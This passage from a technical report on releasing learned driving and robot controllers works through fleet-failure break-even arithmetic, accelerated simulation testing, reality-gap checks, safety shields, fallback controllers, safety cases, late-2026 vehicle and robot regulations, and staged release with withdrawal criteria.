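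Improving ordinary driving would now do little to offset a common-mode event. If Waymo eliminated all its remaining injury crashes, it would avoid 2.1 a day instead of 1.7, and a 200-crash event would still cancel 96 days of benefit. Most of the remaining gain in this calculation would come from making such an event less likely or smaller.

On the basic assumptions, such events would have to happen more than three times a year to make the fleet worse than human drivers. If one happened every ten years, the second part of the formula would add only 200 / 3,650 ≈ 0.05 crashes a day to the 0.37 that Waymo's cars already have. Human drivers have 2.07 a day over the same distance.

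Past driving gives a rough limit on the probability. Waymo's injury rate implies about 182 injury crashes in its entire driverless record, so it has never had a day with 200. The rule of three, applied to the roughly 970 days from the end of October 2023 to the end of June 2026, puts the daily chance of such an event below 3/970, or at most 0.6 expected crashes a day. This is less than the benefit of 1.7, but the limit is unreliable because the fleet was much smaller in 2023 and its software has been updated many times since. An attacker may also be waiting for the fleet to grow.

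The severity of the crashes could change the answer more than their number. When its cars were driving just over 4 million miles a week, Waymo estimated that they prevented about one serious-injury crash every 8 days. The June 2026 figures give about one every 9 days. If 100 of the 200 crashes caused serious injuries, the fleet would need about 900 days, or two and a half years, to prevent the same number of serious-injury crashes.

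The 5% assumption may well be too pessimistic, because the stoppage in Wuhan affected a larger share of the fleet and police reported no injuries. The developer would also have time to react to a flaw that appears only in rare situations. If a flaw added one injury crash per million miles, it would cause about 16 such crashes in 30 days, and the developer could restrict the cars long before there were 200.

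Restricting driverless cars can also lead to more crashes. If Waymo stopped its whole fleet for four months and people drove the same miles themselves, the benchmark implies about 200 additional injury crashes, as many as in the imagined event. A complete shutdown therefore makes sense if it prevents something worse, but keeping the cars away from floods or freeways may protect people just as well with far fewer additional crashes.

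### The same weakness in a factory and in a game

If a car's driving policy depends on colour and fails when the colours change, it could injure people on any street where the new colours appear.

In a factory, a vulnerability would usually spoil parts, and how many depends mainly on how quickly someone detects the fault. Take 100 robots that each complete 480 cycles in a shift, and suppose they make one mistake in 2,000 cycles where workers make one in 1,000. The robots then make 24 fewer faulty parts per shift. Now suppose a new batch of parts in a slightly different colour makes five of the robots fail on every cycle. At one cycle a minute, they spoil 50 parts in ten minutes, which cancels the benefit of about two shifts. If nobody notices for a whole shift, they spoil 2,400 parts and cancel the benefit of 100 shifts.

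Stopping is also easier in a factory. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap, and contrasts this with an aircraft in flight, which has to stay under control. A robot at a fenced bench can usually just stop. A car in the middle lane of a ring road can't stop safely, as the passengers in Wuhan found. A robot that works beside people, or holds something heavy above them, is more like the car, so its developer should count injuries as well as spoiled parts.

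In an Atari game, the same flaw loses only points. If a thousand copies of the Breakout agent that failed when the paddle and ball turned red had been running, they would have lost a thousand games without hurting anyone. The flaw could cause harm only indirectly, for example if a developer took the agent's original score as proof that the training method was reliable and then used that method for a robot. Because failures in games do so little damage, a developer can provoke millions of them to learn how a training method goes wrong before using it on a machine that can injure someone.

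## Deciding whether a learned controller may be released

To decide whether to release a controller, a developer needs to know more than how much harm a failure would cause. The natural order is to define the conditions of use, set the acceptable level of risk, gather evidence, add protection that works even when the policy fails, release the controller in stages, monitor it and withdraw it if necessary. The developer should set the risk limit before testing, because it is tempting to adjust it once the results are in.

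### Conditions of use and acceptable risk

Evidence about a controller applies only to the conditions in which it was gathered. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Autoware, an open-source driving system, for city streets with a 30 mph speed limit, in daylight and in sunny or cloudy weather. Night, rain and faster roads would each need separate evidence. For a robot arm, the description of permitted conditions should cover the parts, the lighting, the tool and whether people can come within reach. It should also state who might attack the controller and how the controller detects that it is leaving those conditions.

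The acceptable risk has to be a number with a named benchmark, because estimates of human crash rates differ. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) puts the national rate for human drivers in the United States at 1.9 reported crashes per million miles, or 3.8 with an estimate for unreported ones. The Michigan data that Liu and colleagues use give 3.0, and the IIHS study gave 4.06 for the cities where Waymo drives. A car with 2.5 crashes per million miles would beat all of these figures except the first, so a developer who picks the benchmark after the test can often pick one that the car passes.

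An average is also not enough, so a developer can set separate limits on crashes with pedestrians and on the number of vehicles that one fault may disable at once. The developer can set the second limit using a break-even calculation like the one in the previous section.

### Why road testing cannot settle the question

Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they cause no more deaths than people do. If R is the probability of driving one mile without a death and C is the desired confidence, the number of miles without a death is

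n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

Human driving in the United States led to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so R is 1 − 0.0000000109. For 95% confidence,

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999999891) ≈ 275 million miles.

This is the rule of three again, since 3 / 0.0000000109 gives the same answer. The table assumes a fleet of 100 cars that drive day and night at an average of 25 mph, as Kalra and Paddock did. The second row applies the same method to a test with one death.

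| Aim, at 95% confidence | Deaths during the test | Miles | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a death rate no higher than the human one | 0 | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| The same | 1 | 435 million | 20 years |
| Show a rate 20% below the human one | about 43 | 5 billion | about 230 years |
| Measure a rate equal to the human one to within 20% | 96 | 8.8 billion | 400 years |

The third row rests on a normal approximation, which *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises as inaccurate when crashes are few. For a car with 80% fewer deaths than human drivers, the approximation gives about 78 million miles, which is less than the 275 million needed with no deaths.

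Less serious outcomes are more common, so road data can show that a controller matches human drivers on injuries long before they can show it for deaths. At the rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough.

Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles are close to Kalra and Paddock's figure, but their calculation requires a record without deaths, a single version of the software, and roads like those where the human rate was measured. Waymo has changed its software many times and has driven mostly on city streets. A developer also can't use such a distance to decide on a first release, because driving that far would already be a release and would expose the public to the failures the test was meant to find.

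### Finding rare crashes faster

A simulator can make dangerous situations happen far more often than they do on real roads, but it is then hard to turn the results back into a crash rate. The adversaries that Kuutti and colleagues trained caused 11,243 collisions in just over 8,000 simulated hours. Those collisions reveal weaknesses but don't show how often crashes would happen in ordinary traffic.

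*Importance sampling* solves this problem by giving each crash a weight:

weight = probability of the run in ordinary traffic / probability of the run in the test

The estimated crash rate is the sum of the weights of all the crashes, divided by the number of runs. Suppose another car cuts in dangerously once in 10,000 runs, and the tested car crashes in one out of ten such cases. The true rate is 1 crash in 100,000 runs. The tester now makes the dangerous cut-in happen in half of the runs, so 5% of them end in a crash. Each crash has a weight of (1/10,000) / (1/2) = 0.0002, and

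0.05 × 0.0002 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000.

Accelerated testing gives the same estimate of the crash rate as ordinary testing, but with far fewer runs. Estimating the rate to within 20% requires about 96 crashes, which takes 9.6 million ordinary runs or about 1,900 accelerated ones.

Real traffic contains many dangerous moves, and testers have to decide which to make more common in simulation. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, used reinforcement learning to train a neural network to make that choice. Most of the simulated traffic copies recorded human driving, while the network chooses when a nearby car should make a hostile move. In an early experiment, ordinary reinforcement learning got stuck because almost every moment in traffic is harmless. The network learned to cause crashes only when the team discarded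 the 99.3% of time steps in which no crash was close.

The table shows how many runs Feng and colleagues needed to estimate a crash rate to within about 30%. In the last two rows, a real car drove on a test track and reacted to virtual traffic.

| Test | Ordinary traffic | Accelerated test |
|---|---|---|
| 400 metres of two-lane highway | 190 million | 91,000 |
| 25 km of three-lane highway | 1.7 million | 1,800 |
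| A roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 |
| Real car, highway track | 25 million | 156 |
| Real car, urban track | 21 million | 117 |

On the two-lane highway, the car crashed in 0.32% of the accelerated runs. After weighting, the estimated crash rate matched the rate in ordinary simulated traffic, about 1.6 crashes in 10 million runs.

### A driving test for Autoware

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines an accelerated test of this kind with a test closer to a driving licence exam. The exam covers 14 skills. For each skill, the program draws cases of low, medium and high difficulty. Difficulty is measured by how hard the car has to brake compared with human drivers in recorded traffic. The car takes each case three times and fails the skill if it collides once.

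Autoware passed 6 of the 14 skills in simulation. These are some of the results:

| Situation | Cases | Cases with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Another car cuts in | 36 | 0% |
| A pedestrian crosses at a crosswalk | 50 | 0% |
| Unprotected left turn | 91 | 3% |
| A car merges into the roundabout | 74 | 46% |
| An oncoming car drifts into the lane | 51 | 71% |
| A pedestrian crosses away from a crosswalk | 33 | 79% |

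In the accelerated test, which took about 3,500 laps of a simulated town, Autoware had an estimated 3 crashes per 1,000 miles. That is roughly 1,000 times the human rate in Michigan. Autoware is a research platform, not a policy trained by reinforcement learning, so the result is weak evidence about learned controllers. The test does show that outsiders can test a driving system without access to its code.

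The laps also revealed faults that nobody had thought to test for in the exam. When another car edged into a small roundabout at one particular relative position, Autoware planned a new path and then froze. Its developers later fixed this. Autoware also failed to slow down for aggressive drivers when it had the right of way, which led to several crashes that would legally have been the other driver's fault.

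The roundabout fault is also a reason to doubt the exam's results. Liu and colleagues claim 95% confidence in a skill from a few dozen cases by assuming that a car that passes one case will very probably pass similar ones. But the freeze appeared only at a specific position, and DQN lost most of its Space Invaders score when the shields moved by three pixels. A developer should test this assumption on many small variations of cases that the controller has passed.

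The team also tried two of the skills on a real Tesla with Full Self-Driving software, and the car passed all ten cases. Even if the cases were a random sample, ten passes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. The team meant this test to demonstrate the method, not to evaluate the Tesla.

### What these tests assume about the simulator

Feng and colleagues call their estimates "unbiased", meaning that the accelerated test gives the same result on average as ordinary traffic in the same simulator. The accelerated test therefore doesn't correct errors caused by unrealistic simulated traffic.

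Liu and colleagues tried to make simulated drivers crash the way people do. Each one sometimes overlooks one of the six nearest road users for a short time, and the team adjusted how often this happens until the types of crash resembled real ones. The simulated drivers then had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in reality. The rates are close, but the team tuned the simulator towards crash statistics, so the match isn't independent proof that the moments before a crash are realistic. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) instead uses records of real crashes to guide the behaviour of simulated traffic.

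The method also needs a good guess about which moves are dangerous. Liu and colleagues base this guess on a model of human driving, because they treat the tested car as a black box. If the car fails at something that people find easy, nothing in that model would lead the program to make the situation more common. The failure may then never appear, or appear once with a weight close to 1. In the cut-in example, one such crash in 2,000 runs would add 1/2,000 to the estimate, which is 50 times the rest of the estimate. A tester should therefore report the largest weights along with the crash rate.

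These simulators cannot reproduce some failures. Feng and colleagues vary the road layout and the movement of other vehicles, but not weather or temporary road works, so their test could not have revealed Waymo's construction-zone failures. In the tests of Autoware, the software received the true positions of all objects instead of camera images, so perception errors could not occur.

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of the differences between simulated and real tests. It distinguishes *false confidence*, where a simulator misses failures that occur in reality, from *false alarms*, where it produces failures that would not occur in reality. False confidence is more dangerous, since false alarms mainly waste engineers' time. Only 61 of the studies measured more than one kind of outcome, such as both sensor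 accuracy and driving behaviour. Using a real car or recorded data in part of a test does not guarantee that the result is correct.

The most direct check on a simulator is to repeat a random sample of its tests on a track and compare the results. If the controller passed 50 of these tests in simulation and also passes them all on the track, the rule of three suggests that it would fail on the track in at most about 6% of the tests it passes in simulation. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compares several setups between full simulation and real driving, including a real vehicle that reacts to virtual surroundings. These intermediate setups help to locate the reason why simulated and real results differ.

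None of this evidence covers deliberate attacks, so the developer also needs the tests described in earlier sections. A policy that has undergone robustness training needs the same tests, because the training may also have changed its ordinary behaviour.

### A shield that checks each action

Testing will not find every failure, so a controller needs protection that doesn't rely on the policy. A *shield* is a separate safety layer that allows a command only if a safe course of action would still be available afterwards, and otherwise replaces it with a permitted one.

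Suppose a car drives at 20 metres per second, 25 metres behind another car travelling at 15. The policy chooses a new action every half second, and both cars can brake at 6 metres per second squared. The shield assumes the worst, that the car ahead brakes fully right now. That car would stop after

15² / (2 × 6) = 18.75 metres.

For each possible action, the shield calculates the gap the following car needs now. It adds the distance the car would cover in the next half second to the distance the car would then need to stop, and subtracts 18.75 metres.

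| Action | Distance in half a second | Braking distance afterwards | Gap needed | Verdict at 25 metres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 10.25 m | 36.75 m | 28.25 m | Blocked |
| Keep the same speed | 10 m | 33.33 m | 24.58 m | Allowed |
| Brake fully | 9.25 m | 24.08 m | 14.58 m | Allowed |

If the policy outputs a command to accelerate, the shield holds the speed instead. Half a second later it repeats the calculation, and full braking is still safe because the shield has only allowed actions that leave enough room for it. The shield would have stopped the imitation policy that kept accelerating towards a slowing car in the tests by Kuutti and colleagues. The rule is also short enough for engineers to prove correct, which they can't do for a neural network with millions of parameters.

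The proof holds only if the measurements and assumptions are right. If the true gap is 20 metres but the sensors report 25, the shield still allows the car to keep its speed. If the car ahead then brakes fully, the following car hits it at about 7.4 metres per second, or 27 km/h. If the perception system misses the car ahead, the shield allows every action. Kuutti and colleagues varied road friction in their simulations, and neither car could observe it. On the most slippery road, both cars could brake at only about 3.9 metres per second squared, and keeping the same speed would require a gap of about 32 metres.

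A developer can subtract the largest expected sensor error from every measured distance. With a margin of 3 metres, the shield in the example would treat the gap as 22 metres and make the car slow down. Larger margins make trips slower, and unnecessary hard braking can cause a rear-end collision. Giving the shield its own sensor, for example a radar when the policy mainly uses cameras, protects against errors that affect only one type of sensor. It also makes an attack harder, because a printed pattern that misleads a camera is unlikely to change the radar's distance measurement.

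### Fallback controllers and limits on robot arms

A *fallback controller* takes over completely when the policy or a sensor seems to have failed. It is usually much simpler than the policy, perhaps able only to stay in the lane, slow down and pull over, so engineers can verify it more thoroughly. It has to take over early enough to recover, so a controller that can brake but not swerve must take over while the car still has room to stop.

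Stopping is not always safe, so the developer has to test the fallback throughout the operational design domain, and with many vehicles using it at once.

Robot arms have an advantage here, because a few physical limits can prevent many injuries. One option is to stop the arm before a person can reach it. Suppose the arm moves at 1 metre per second, its safety system needs 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm then travels another 0.15 metres during the 0.3 seconds it takes to stop. Safety engineers commonly assume that a person walks at 1.6 metres per second. With 0.1 metres for sensor error, the arm has to begin stopping when the person is

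1.6 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.1 ≈ 1 metre away.

The other option is to let people touch the robot but limit its speed and force so that contact doesn't injure them. Sensors in the joints can enforce a force limit even if a patterned object has completely misled the cameras. The limit gives less protection if the robot holds a knife, and none against a heavy part it drops. Both options slow the robot down, so a developer should measure success rate and cycle time with the limits on.

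### What goes into a safety case

A *safety case* combines all of this into one argument. It starts with a claim, such as that a car poses no unreasonable risk in stated conditions, then divides it into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. A reviewer can then see where the argument depends on an assumption rather than a test.

Waymo has published its method for deciding whether its cars are ready. Liu and colleagues say it divides hazards into three groups. Architectural hazards come from the car's hardware and software, behavioural hazards from how the car drives, and in-service operational hazards from running the service. The table sorts failures from earlier sections into these groups. Its entries are illustrations, not Waymo's own claims.

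| Hazard | Claim | Evidence | What would refute the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architectural | The car can reach a safe place after any one sensor fails | Tests with each sensor switched off in turn | One cause, such as mud, that blinds several sensors together |
| Behavioural | The car does not enter closed lanes | Results for each type of closure, in simulation and on a track | A type of closure that nobody tested |
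| In-service | Stranded passengers get help within ten minutes | Drills with many cars stopped at once | A network failure that stops more cars than staff can handle |

The last column is the most useful part for a reviewer. A developer who can't fill it in probably hasn't looked hard enough for weaknesses.

Liu and colleagues object that companies disclose too little about their tests for outsiders to judge them, and that Waymo's method examines the parts of the system separately. They want independent testers to test the whole car as a black box. Such tests would make a safety case more credible but can't replace it, because they would almost certainly miss a backdoor with a rare trigger. A safety case can also include supply-chain checks on the data, code and weights.

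### What laws and standards require in late 2026

No single law covers all learned controllers. The table lists the main rules for vehicles and robots and whether they deal with deliberate attacks.

| Text | Applies to | Main requirement | Deliberate attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Automated lane keeping on motorways, up to 130 km/h | No collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable | Refers to Regulation No. 155 |
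| UN Regulation No. 155 | Cybersecurity of road vehicles | A certified security management system and a risk assessment for each vehicle type | Manufacturers must test their security measures before approval |
| NHTSA's Standing General Order | Automated vehicles in the United States | Crash reports, within five days for the most serious crashes | No tests |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | High-risk AI systems | Appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Measures against poisoned data or models and adversarial inputs, where appropriate |
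| EU Machinery Regulation | Machinery, including industrial robots, from 20 January 2027 | Safe design, with outside assessment of safety functions that use self-evolving machine learning | Control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts |
| ISO 10218 (2025) | Industrial robots and their installation | Risk assessment and protective measures, such as limits on speed and force | Cybersecurity where it affects safety |

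Regulation No. 155 comes closest to requiring tests against attackers. Its list of threats includes manipulating the information a sensor collects, for example by holding a magnet near a gearbox sensor. But manufacturers decide which tests are sufficient, subject to the approval authority, and the regulation was not written with neural networks in mind. Article 15 of the AI Act describes attacks on learned policies most clearly, but it calls for protective measures without prescribing a particular test. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not yet apply, and whether they will cover a given robot depends on the robot's function and the product law governing it. None of the six texts requires a developer to train an adversary against the finished policy.

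The UN regulations apply in countries that have adopted them, including Japan and the members of the European Union, but not in the United States. In January 2026, a UN working party agreed on broader rules for automated driving, based on a safety management system, a safety case, tests and monitoring in use.

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal agency examines how well a driverless car drives before it goes into service. In January 2025, NHTSA proposed AV STEP, a voluntary programme in which companies would submit to independent assessment in return for easier exemptions from vehicle rules. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in 2026, would require developers to prepare a safety case. States can set stricter rules. California, for example, requires a permit for driverless operation, which allowed it to ban Waymo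 from its freeways.

Companies can also follow industry standards. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but are inadequate for the situation, ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles, and UL 4600 covers safety cases. Liu and colleagues consider them necessary but insufficient, because the standards focus on the vehicle and its components rather than on how the vehicle behaves in traffic.

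### Releasing in stages, monitoring and withdrawing

A first release should be large enough to provide evidence and small enough that a shared fault can't do much harm. Suppose a developer starts with 100 cars that each drive about 140 miles a day, like Waymo's. To show with 95% confidence that they have no more injury crashes than Waymo's human benchmark of 3.77 per million miles, they need

3 / 3.77 ≈ 0.8 million miles without an injury crash,

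which takes about two months. This is a demanding test. Even a car as safe as Waymo's present fleet would have only a 59% chance of passing it. If the developer allows one crash, the distance rises to 1.26 million miles, or three months, and the same car's chance of passing rises to 79%.

The developer has to choose between these plans before testing starts. If it chose the shorter test and extended it only if a crash occurred, a car no safer than the benchmark would pass almost 8% of the time instead of 5%.

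Crashes are too rare to serve as the only warning. A developer can also track near misses, requests for help and the number of times the shield blocks a command. Blocked commands are easy to overlook because a good shield prevents the crash that would have drawn attention to the policy. If a fleet averages two blocked commands a month, the chance of seven or more in one month without any underlying change is less than 0.5%. A jump like that might come from a faulty update, a new kind of road works or someone testing an attack.

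Each new version of the software should go through the full set of simulated tests, including a test for every failure found so far, and then through its own small release. Updating all cars on the same day gives up most of the protection of a staged release, though an urgent safety fix may justify the risk.

Before release, the developer should write down the conditions for withdrawing the controller and name a person who can order the withdrawal without asking the sales department. One condition might be that a vehicle enters a closed lane with workers present, even once and even if no one is hurt. The withdrawal can be limited to one type of road or weather, as long as the controller can reliably recognise that road type or weather. The developer also needs to keep the last version that worked, check its hash before reinstalling it and practise bringing the vehicles to a safe place without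 blocking the road.
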